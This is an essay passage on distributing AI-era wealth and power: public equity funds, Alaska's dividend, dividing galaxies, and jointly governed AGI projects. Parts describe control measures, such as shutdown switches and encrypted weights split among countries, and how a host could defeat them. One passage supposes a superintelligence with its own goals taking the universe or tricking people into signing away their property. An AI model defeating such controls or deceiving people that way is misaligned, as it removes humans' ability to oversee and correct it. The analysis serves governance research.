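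This ranking isn't strict, because a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholders would have, and personal shares might carry no votes at all. Computing power, which Trammell and Ho do not rank, could give its holder a lot of control or very little. An allowance on a company's servers resembles a cash income because the company can close the account. Someone who owns a chip and keeps it at home has more control because she physically possesses it.

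A government could give people cash and let those who want shares buy them, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. First, people who are used to living on wages might save too little. Second, a fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals could. Third, concentrated ownership might harm everyone else, because a few very rich owners could gain too much political influence. Someone who sells her shares to a dominant owner gets the money, but the owner's added power affects her neighbours too.

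### From Altman's fund to the plans of 2026

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares. It would also tax privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in dollars. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of the shares and the dollars.

Altman assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and land, worth about $30 trillion, would double in value within ten years. He also assumed that the tax would lower both values by 15%. Taxing the remaining $136 trillion would pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year, roughly $8,500 of it in shares.

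The tax would gradually transfer much of a company's ownership to citizens. If a company issues new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year, its original owners hold 78% of it after ten years and less than half after 28. Citizens could sell the shares they had already received, though Altman wanted to stop them from selling or borrowing against future payments. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to set limits on the tax, because he worried that people would keep voting themselves more money. The same amendment could set a minimum to protect citizens from a government that wanted to pay less.

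Most 2026 plans would put the shares in a fund. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Its returns could go directly to citizens, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), though Congress would probably have to authorise the government to hold the shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

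Companies would give the shares voluntarily. According to a report cited in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), Altman raised the idea with President Trump in 2025, and officials have since held preliminary talks with AI companies. Altman has suggested a stake of 5% in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The Fulcrum values such stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta at around $800 billion.

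Senator Sanders's 50% tax, payable in shares, would be compulsory. According to the summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, including new ones as they reach that size. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year. If all of that went directly to people, each would receive just over $1,000 a year, but the bill also lets the government spend the money on health care, education or housing. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

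Some on the right are also interested in public ownership. Vice President J. D. Vance says Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership of US AI firms*.

The table compares the two American plans with funds that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue. The Norwegian figure comes from Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. The table assumes that the fund of donated shares would also pay out 5% a year.

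| Fund | Value per person | Yearly cash payment per person | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated 5% stakes | $2,300 | $120 | Undecided |
| Sanders's 50% tax | $20,500 | Up to about $1,000 | Seven commissioners |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $120,000 | $1,000 in 2025 | A state corporation |
| Norway's oil fund | More than $390,000 | None; it pays for public services | The fund's managers |

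### Who would use the votes

Sanders wants his fund to control companies as well as pay dividends. Its commission would use the fund's votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would take equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding, presumably including half of any special shares that give founders extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

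Citizens would have no direct say in these votes. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would be a check on the people who run AI companies today. But anyone who won over four of them could block decisions at every large American AI company, so the fund might concentrate power that rival companies now hold separately.

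A government can also own shares without using them to control the company. The US government converted $11.1 billion of subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of nearly 10% but took no board seats, as Thubron notes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks even a small stake without votes could be useful to AI companies, because they could argue that they were returning something to society. Such a stake would give citizens some money and the companies political protection.

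That protection could make regulation harder. Thubron cites critics who say a government has a conflict of interest when it regulates a company it partly owns. Citizens would face a milder version of this conflict, because a safety rule that delayed a profitable model might also reduce their dividends.

Giving each citizen shares would keep a few people from holding all the votes. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, complains that current plans leave the shares with the government and do not explain how a citizen would earn or hold a stake. But dividing Sanders's half equally among all Americans would give each person about one vote in 680 million. Most small shareholders in American companies already don't vote. Citizens would need something like a union to vote their shares together, and its leaders would hold much of the power that the commissioners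 would have had.

### Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that sets aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue. Nobody can spend the principal without amending the constitution. The income is less protected, because the amendment sends it to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

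A separate law sets the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. Together, they receive slightly more than half of the fund's average annual income over that period.

In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, the legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends under this formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half of what people had expected after the legislature's decision. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it did not hold a vote.

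A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to send the money to residents automatically each year, without the governor being able to veto it. The state's supreme court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. Justice Winfree (2017) wrote for the court that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from Alaska's ban on earmarking public money, but not income coming out of it. The legislature therefore had to approve the dividend every year, and the governor could reduce it.

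Wielechowski told the Associated Press (2017) that the dividend now needed to be in the constitution. The Alaska Department of Law welcomed the ruling in *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), as the state tried to resolve its "fiscal crisis". In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to pay the full dividend, but the legislature kept approving less. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

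The legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, so residents had relied for more than three decades on a guarantee that did not exist. The fund itself survived the dispute because the constitution protected it. An AI fund with the same design would probably keep its shares too, but its founders would have to protect the payments explicitly. If they did, a government in a crisis could not touch the dividend and would have to raise taxes or cut services instead.

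Alaskans could also vote, sue and organise against the cut, and the state still needed them to work. Even so, they kept only about half the payment that year, and people with less influence would probably do no better.

### Russians sold their vouchers

From 1992, nearly 150 million Russian citizens could each collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in state companies. The government could not cut this stake later, but people could sell their vouchers, and many soon did.

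Vouchers traded for roughly $4 to $20 each. Even at $20, all of them together were worth only about $3 billion, although they could buy large parts of Russian industry. The price was low partly because nobody knew whether the companies would ever pay a dividend. A factory's managers could judge that much better than a pensioner who needed food.

Insiders gained control by buying cheap vouchers, but also in two ways that a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped. Most companies chose a form of privatisation that let their workers and managers buy 51% of the voting shares at a very low price. In 1995, under a separate scheme, banks lent the government money against its shares in large oil and metals companies, and ended up with the shares when it did not repay.

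An inalienable share, which its holder cannot sell, pledge or give away, would at least prevent a quick sale. Suppose each American received shares worth $20,500, the value per person of Sanders's fund. Someone behind on her rent might accept $5,000 for them. If AI companies then grew tenfold in value, she would have given up shares worth $205,000 and the vote that came with them.

But a citizen who could not sell her share could not use it to raise money in an emergency or get out of a failing company. One remedy would be to give every citizen a stake in a broad fund whose managers could trade shares, but not let citizens sell their stakes. The ban on selling would also have to cover votes, because otherwise a buyer who wanted control could pay her for her vote and let her keep the share.

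### What if the government no longer needs its citizens?

Alaska and Russia still needed people to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen to governments that didn't need human workers. It argues that people could gradually lose control of society as AI replaces them, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

In their account, governments serve citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. If AI systems did this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little by ignoring its people. Better surveillance would also let it stop protests before they spread.

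Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but cannot vote out the ruler. The Gulf monarchies are a better example of people receiving a share of national wealth without having much say in how the country is run.

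Payments from the government could even increase its power over citizens. People have some leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, but this reverses if they come to depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that under redistribution, people would no longer have to worry about whether companies need them, but would have to worry about whether the government will keep acting in their interests.

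Owning capital would not fully solve this either. People might have plenty of money while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until necessities became unaffordable. A fixed cash income would then lose its value. Shares in those companies would protect people better, as long as property rights survived AGI.

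Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Each rich person keeps paying taxes because the others' taxes fund a legal system that would punish him and make him pay if he stopped. They see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting forever.

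Pensions are weak evidence for this, though. Old people vote in large numbers, many have children who work, and today's workers expect to need a pension themselves. The owner of a robot factory has no similar reason to expect to live on a basic income one day. Trammell and Ho also admit that the arrangement could be fragile. They note that, by the same reasoning, wealthy owners could keep making charitable payments forever if each refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped, and say they know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

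Norway is more encouraging, because it became very rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if a country builds them first. But Norway still needs its workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer did. Continued elections would not guarantee that citizens kept their power. Kulveit and colleagues expect that voting might go on while politicians increasingly relied on AI systems to write laws and explain them.

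The position paper on token taxes (taxes on the use of AI models) concludes that governments should adopt them before losing the incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters still have influence, but an early law may not protect the payments. Alaska's dividend was also promised in law early on, and one governor was able to halve it.

### What a holder could defend

If the payments stopped, citizens' options would depend on what they held.

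| What each person holds | What she could do | What she would still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A cash income | Vote, protest or sue | A government that answers to voters and courts |
| A stake in a public fund | Press the fund to vote against a company's directors | Managers who act for citizens |
| Her own voting shares | Join other owners to replace the directors, or sell | Courts and an honest share register |
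| Computing power on a company's servers | Sue for access | The company and the courts |
| Chips in her own home | Keep using them | Electricity, spare parts and protection from seizure |
| Machines that she can switch off | Shut them down until payment resumes | Other owners doing the same, and a switch that still works |

A cash income is the hardest stake to defend, because its holder owns nothing that the payer needs. Voting shares protect their holders much better against a company that refuses to pay, since shareholders can dismiss the people responsible. They help less against a government that wants to take them, because shares are entries in a register, and a government that controlled the courts and the police could cancel them without the owner's cooperation.

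Physical control of machines does not depend on a register. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which each citizen owns particular machines, fitted with a device that lets her direct them, shut them down or destroy them. Millions of people could withdraw their machines, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. One person alone would achieve almost nothing, but if a tenth of the owners joined in, a tenth of the machines would stop.

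Trammell and Ho present these "kill switches" as an illustration and warn of immense risks if they are badly implemented. Criminals could break into the switches, or owners could use them for blackmail. A factory might be able to stop for a week, but a hospital needs continuous power. An AI-run police force could also arrest the organisers of a shutdown or disable the switches before anyone used them.

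The switches would also matter less as new machines were built without them. If the stock of machines doubled every year and only those already in use had switches, citizens could stop only about 3% of all machines after five years. The law would have to cover new machines too, and companies would have good reason to resist a device that let strangers halt their work. Voters would need to overcome that resistance while human workers could still stop the economy by striking.

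## How could stars and galaxies be divided in advance?

Nobody owns the stars yet, so rivals could divide them without taking them from anyone, whereas a government that wants to give its citizens company shares has to take those shares from somebody. There are also so many stars that even a small share of them could satisfy almost any ordinary wish.

### How much there is to share

Because space is expanding, about 95% of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for any spacecraft to reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that about 20 billion galaxies are still physically within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, like the Milky Way, that makes 2 × 10^21 stars. Dividing the galaxies equally among 8.3 billion people would give each person 2.4. If people settle only the Milky Way, each would get 12 stars.

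*If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. The world's wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so each dollar would buy 4.4 million stars, and a galaxy would cost about $22,500. If only the Milky Way were available, a single star would cost $4,500.

| Net worth | Share of people | Galaxies each | Stars each, Milky Way only |
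|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000–100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000–1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | About 5 million | About 25 million |
| Any, under equal division | 100% | 2.4 | 12 |

Anyone with more than the average wealth of about $54,000 per person would get more from this division than from an equal one, but most people have less than that.

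These figures assume that nobody else lives in the galaxies, that probes can travel at almost the speed of light, and that one star is as good as another. The last assumption is the weakest. Because the universe is expanding, a probe could return only from galaxies within half the reachable distance, and a sphere of half the radius contains only an eighth of the galaxies. The owner of a more distant galaxy could send a probe there but would never learn what happened to it. A fair division would therefore have to give everyone a mixture of near and far galaxies.

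### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in 1967 and binds all the major space powers, forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. Under the treaty, a government therefore cannot own a star or give one to its citizens, and two powers that each took half the stars would be in breach. But any member can leave on one year's notice.

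The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the natural resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system the common heritage of mankind. Its members promised to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining became feasible. Fewer than 20 states belong to it. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the biggest space powers stayed out.

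Several countries have since passed laws that let private owners keep what they extract in space. The United States did so for its citizens and companies in 2015, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing, where a trawler owns its catch but not the sea. The Artemis Accords, principles for space exploration that the United States drew up outside the UN, also state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. More than 40 countries have signed them, while China and Russia are planning a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

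The comparison with fishing works for an asteroid mine but not for a star. A company that surrounded a star with solar panels could take all its energy without claiming to own the star, leaving nothing of value for anyone else. If national laws of this kind applied to other star systems, they would amount to first come, first served.

### Five ways to hand out the claims

First come, first served needs no agreement, so it would probably apply if nobody agreed on another rule. It would favor whoever was ahead when AGI arrived. A probe that could copy itself from local materials might let its owner settle most of the reachable universe with a single wave of launches. The race could also waste much of the resources at stake. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), competitors might use up the energy of whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to the speed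 of light, and the winners might be people who care only about acquiring more. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could harvest a star quickly enough for the waste to be large.

An auction would give the galaxies to the people who wanted them most among those who could pay. But perhaps few people want a galaxy they will never see. If an auction raised only 1% of the world's wealth, or $4.5 trillion, each galaxy would sell for $225, and an equal split of the proceeds would give each person about $540. A $50 billion bid would buy more than 1% of the galaxies within reach. Later generations might regard such a sale as theft and cancel it.

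Equal shares treat everyone alike and are easy to explain, but they require an agreed list of people and a rule about whether holders may sell. Under collective administration, a common body would own everything and license its use, as the Moon Agreement intended for the solar system. That would prevent a cheap sale to a few buyers, but whoever controlled the body would control everything, and a majority could forbid the uses that a minority valued most.

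Any of these rules could also apply in stages, with people dividing a little now and the rest later. People would lose little by waiting. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates the yearly loss from the expansion of space at about one part in five billion, or about four galaxies. Waiting a thousand years would mean losing one part in five million.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project combined several of these rules in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance for its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

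Commentators describe the plan as giving everyone a claim on space resources, which they could eventually trade for property on Earth. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing 10% of the resources immediately, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on. A separate idea is to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically.

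Dividing space in stages gives people time to correct a bad first division, but whoever did best out of the first 10% would also have a century to become strong enough to rewrite the rules for the rest. A smaller first stage would reduce this danger. One critic of the plan would allocate only what lies within 1,000 light-years of Earth and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to some later contest or civic process. The first shell contains on the order of ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people, and almost everything else would remain open. But it also contains the solar system, which matters most for power in the first few centuries.

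The altruism prize would give away a tenth of the galaxies, or two billion. If a million people qualified, each would get 2,000, more than 800 times an equal share. The same critic doubts that the prize would encourage much real altruism, because people would learn to do whatever the judges measured. It might still do some good if the judges considered only what people did before anyone had heard of the prize, but then it could not encourage altruism.

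### Would tradable claims make inequality permanent?

The main objection to the plan is that today's poor would sell their claims to today's rich, as most Russians sold their vouchers, and that the resulting concentration of ownership would last as long as the stars do. How much the rich could buy depends on the price. The 26 people each worth more than $50 billion own about $2.7 trillion in total. If each person's share sold for $50,000, they could buy 54 million shares, less than 1% of the total, but at $500 they could buy 5.4 billion, nearly two-thirds. A waiting period would help if people used it to find out what their shares were worth, but that might be hard to know before anyone had settled another star system.

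The humorous essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes light of the worry that a few rich owners will rule, which it considers unlikely. It notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so if he ended up with galaxies, the worst-off person might still own a terraformed moon in one of them.

Critics of the *AI 2040* plan reply that more is at stake than luxuries. A second mansion adds little to a rich person's life, but people who could run their minds on computers might use extra energy to live longer. Somebody with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The person with one galaxy would still live for an unimaginably long time, so this argument will persuade only people who care about the gap itself or think that a very long life can still end too soon.

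The essay is less reassuring about power. Someone who lives on a donated moon depends on the donor, and the donor's successors, to leave her alone. She might still be safe if defence in space turns out to be much easier than attack. Forethought considers this case, in which each star system could govern itself without much fear of conquest. Ownership could then be very unequal without anyone being able to give orders to everyone else. If attack is easier, even someone who owned 79 galaxies would have little protection against an owner with five million.

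Expecting a permanent division could also do harm before AGI arrives. People who believe they will keep forever whatever they hold on a certain day have reason to take reckless risks before that day and to fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The supplement describes a version of this problem, in which people who expect bargaining power to decide the division spend the transition competing for position instead of reducing the danger.

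### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic who proposed the shells also wants to make each person's share inalienable, so that nobody could sell it, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. The law already protects some entitlements this way. Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid people from selling their organs.

Making shares inalienable would block value trades, such as one in which a majority keeps the Milky Way and a minority takes the distant galaxies. If the minority were 1% of people and could buy claims, it could end up with almost 100 times its original share, and the other 99% would get something they preferred.

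The rule could allow people to exchange space claims only for other space claims, so that everyone would still own some part of space. But in this example the 1% own just 1% of the Milky Way, which is not much to offer for nearly everything beyond it. The critic doubts that many galaxies would go unused, because their owners could at least mine them and send the output home. But nothing sent home from about seven-eighths of the galaxies would ever arrive.

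### A rentable share of the Sun

Renting is a possible compromise, and it would be much easier to organise within our solar system. The forum post *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a future, decades or centuries from now, in which spacecraft around the Sun power most of the economy. Each of nine billion people would own an equal share of the Sun's output, and each share would be roughly 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

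Anyone could collect sunlight up to her own share for free. A company that collected more would have to rent the difference. Owners would list their prices in a central register, and the state would match the company with the cheapest unclaimed share, bill it and pass the money to the owner. The company could not choose whose share it rented, because employers might otherwise require people to rent out their sunlight cheaply in order to get a job.

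The author worries that the charge would discourage the first solar companies, when capturing even 1% of the Sun's light would make energy very cheap for everyone. The matching rule should prevent most of this. If companies used only a tenth of the sunlight, nine-tenths of the owners would have no tenant and would undercut one another until the rent was close to zero. For the same reason, the scheme would pay people almost nothing until sunlight became scarce, and the author expects it to be of little use this century.

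Violations of this scheme would be easier to detect than violations of a division of galaxies, because solar panels are hard to hide and a court on Earth could learn of a violation within hours instead of millions of years. But the scheme requires a single authority that can make every company around the Sun pay. If the largest company were stronger than that authority, the owners of the sunlight would depend on the company's willingness to pay them, much as Alaskans depend on their state for their dividend, and they would have even less bargaining power.

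### Counting people who can copy themselves

An equal division also gives people a reason to multiply. Someone whose mind ran on a computer could make 10 billion copies of herself before the count, and together they would hold more than half of everything. *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests that if the Sun were divided into shares, she might run a million copies long enough to manipulate the market and then put all but one into storage.

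One proposed answer is to treat all copies of a person as a single holder. Anyone who copied herself would split her share with the copies, so she would gain nothing by copying. But the copies would live separate lives. After a century, a copy might have her own friends, beliefs and projects, yet she would own a tiny fraction of what her neighbours had because of a decision someone else made before she existed.

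Closing the list before copying becomes possible would be simpler, and officials could check it against birth records. But children and digital minds that came later could get a share only by inheriting one, and if holders can never give their shares away, even inheritance would need a special exception. Dividing the resources in stages would let newcomers into the later rounds, but each round would reopen the question of who counts.

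Neither answer deals with people who have very large families, or create many new digital minds, and raise them to share the same aims. A rule about copies would not apply, because these would be different people. The critic who favours inalienable shares replies that forcibly aligning offspring with their parents or creators might violate the offspring's rights. That would rule out the crudest methods, but parents can pass on a religion or a political cause without force. A fixed total for each family line would remove the incentive to multiply in this way, though children from large families would then start life poorer than others.

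### Is it too soon to divide anything?

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the lands beyond Europe between them. They had no maps of these lands, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The forum post *Carving up the future* uses this as a warning and argues that it is far too early to divide even the solar system. It recommends first agreeing on a minimum that almost everybody could accept, such as a future with no immortal sadistic dictators and no minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

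A century of reflection would lose only about 400 of 20 billion galaxies, which supports this view. Rivals who want to insure each other cannot wait that long, but a treaty could fix their shares now, leave the use of the stars for later and ban interstellar probes in the meantime. Forethought also favours delaying the launches, partly to allow time to write rules for the AI enforcers it wants every probe to carry. But one successful violation could be permanent, because if someone secretly launched self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light, nothing sent years later could overtake them.

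Dividing the solar system is more urgent, because a country that took most of the Sun's energy could become overwhelmingly powerful long before any probe reached another galaxy. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists competition for the solar system's resources as one reason why rules for deep space are crucial. Unfortunately, governments may find it easier to agree about the galaxies. 80,000 Hours suggests that because states care little about the very distant future, they might give up far-off claims to show goodwill, though it is unclear whether they behave this way in practice. Giving up claims that a government doesn't value today is also weak evidence that it will honour the agreement once they become valuable.

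The forum post *On owning galaxies* objects to handing out claims at all. It argues that a claim to a star, like any other property, would last only while somebody with enough force upheld it. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold once the Spanish could take it. A superintelligence with its own goals would have no reason to leave the universe to humans, and even one that formally respected contracts could trick people into signing everything away.

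A commenter replies that property could survive if AI systems continue to follow their developers' published instructions, which tell them to obey the law. The company owners and officials in charge during the transition would mostly be rich people with a stake in the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it. This is a reasonable argument that large existing fortunes might survive. It is a much weaker argument that a new law promising everyone an equal number of stars would survive, because the people best placed to uphold that law would get more without it.

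## Would building AGI jointly keep power plural?

Even under a treaty that divides the stars, someone would still control the most powerful AI and might later ignore the treaty. Some proposals would therefore have rivals build, own and govern AGI together, so that none has a separate system to use against the others. This would keep power plural only if neither the country that hosts the machines nor the people who run them could take over the project.

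| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Member countries | Members, according to use; the US held more than half until 1973 | Members, through their own ground stations |
| An Intelsat for AGI | The US 52%, eight other founders 15%, others 33% | Countries only; major decisions need two-thirds | Members; other countries that stop training frontier models get restricted access |
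| Open Global Investment | Investors anywhere | Shareholders, with more votes for some shares | Customers, where governments allow it |
| A joint US-China laboratory | The two countries | Undecided | Each country, with its own version and about half the computing power |

### How Intelsat shared control

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s, but it chose to share one, Intelsat. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the members divided control. Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American total.

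The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as more countries joined, but the interim rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so it could block anything. For 14 important kinds of decision, it also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the United States could then go ahead without Europe. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

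Intelsat's permanent agreements came into force in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, and began to transfer management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat. When it signed the interim terms, the United States had expected to lose its dominant position, and it still went through with the change. This is encouraging for advance agreements, because a country with a large technological lead accepted a smaller share on roughly the schedule it had promised.

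But the United States had good reasons to keep this promise. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which it could hardly win by imposing a network on other countries. It also needed ground stations abroad, which foreign governments had to build or permit. Armed forces set up separate satellite systems, so the members shared telephone and television links rather than military power. A country with AGI could use it at home without anyone's permission, for war as well as business.

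MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. They do not claim that a joint project is the right way to build AGI, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than other large projects. They point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. That gives the allies some bargaining power, but they could lose it if AGI enabled the United States to make everything it now buys from them.

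### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill based a draft treaty on the precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop AGI inside it.

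The project would reserve 67% of its shares for the founders, give 10% to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and sell the other 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share counts as a vote, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes to reach two-thirds, and the other founders together would hold 15%. It could therefore pass major decisions with its close allies' support, and no decision could pass without it.

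Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the US tries to seize them once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would also stop the companies developing the model from taking a complete copy.

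These safeguards would be hard to build. A model has to be in working form to run, so a host that controlled the building might copy it from the running machines. The host might also disable the switches before it acted. MacAskill proposes dividing the parameters only "if technically feasible", and he expects many details of the plan to be wrong. He admits that limiting the founders to such a small group would be unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a larger group may not be feasible.

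The timing of the renegotiation is also a problem. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the United States still needed their ground stations, but these talks could begin after the United States already had AGI on its territory. Its allies can threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment today, but that threat may be much weaker by then. The allies would do better to negotiate the permanent shares before the project succeeds.

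### A company that anyone can buy into

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on property law instead of a new treaty. One or more companies, probably American, would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. No single country could own more than, say, 20%. Bostrom thinks this could happen much sooner than an international project, because leading AI companies already sell shares to many investors.

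He also thinks it would spread ownership more widely than an AGI project run by the US government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is roughly 0.90–0.92. For a government project owned equally by all Americans, it would be 0.96, because the other 96% of humanity would own nothing.

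Owning shares may still give people very little control. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, shares that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company's founders held 0.1% of its shares in the 1,000-vote class and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would hold just over half the votes. Investors around the world could receive the other 99.9% of the profits without having the power to dismiss the management. Bostrom would ideally spread votes as widely as profits, which is the opposite of Anthropic's plan for its founders.

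Bostrom suggests restraining the managers through stronger internal oversight, a board that meets more often and government regulation. The government is harder to restrain. He wants it to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rich and influential shareholders would have a reason to defend that promise, since they would lose money if the government broke it. But the government could take only the foreigners' shares, or compensate its own citizens, and most of the influential people in the country might then support the seizure.

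The company could also keep data centres and copies of its model abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. In Bostrom's version of the kill switch, the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending coded messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent. No country could shut down the project alone, so blackmail would be harder than under MacAskill's plan, if that plan lets each founder's switch work by itself.

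Bostrom concedes that an AGI company might be more tempting to nationalise than a defence contractor, because it would make enormous profits and employ few people. The US government could also refuse to let the company sell its best systems abroad. Foreign investors would then receive dividends while their own countries fell further behind in military power. He therefore thinks China might continue its own project even if it owned many of the shares.

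### One laboratory for the United States and China

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals work in the same laboratory. The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one.

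Goldstein and Salib start from the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gives its best model to the other, the other catches up immediately and neither can dominate. But a simple promise to share would not be credible, because one country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. They therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that both countries know they have access to the most advanced AI. Each country would also need enough computing power to run it, so the two would divide that computing power about equally.

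A government could still run a secret project, and the joint laboratory might make that easier. The government could take the shared model, improve it on hidden chips using methods its researchers had learned at the laboratory, and keep the result for itself. The laboratory would probably catch up because it would have many more chips, unless the secret project found a way to improve its AI extremely quickly.

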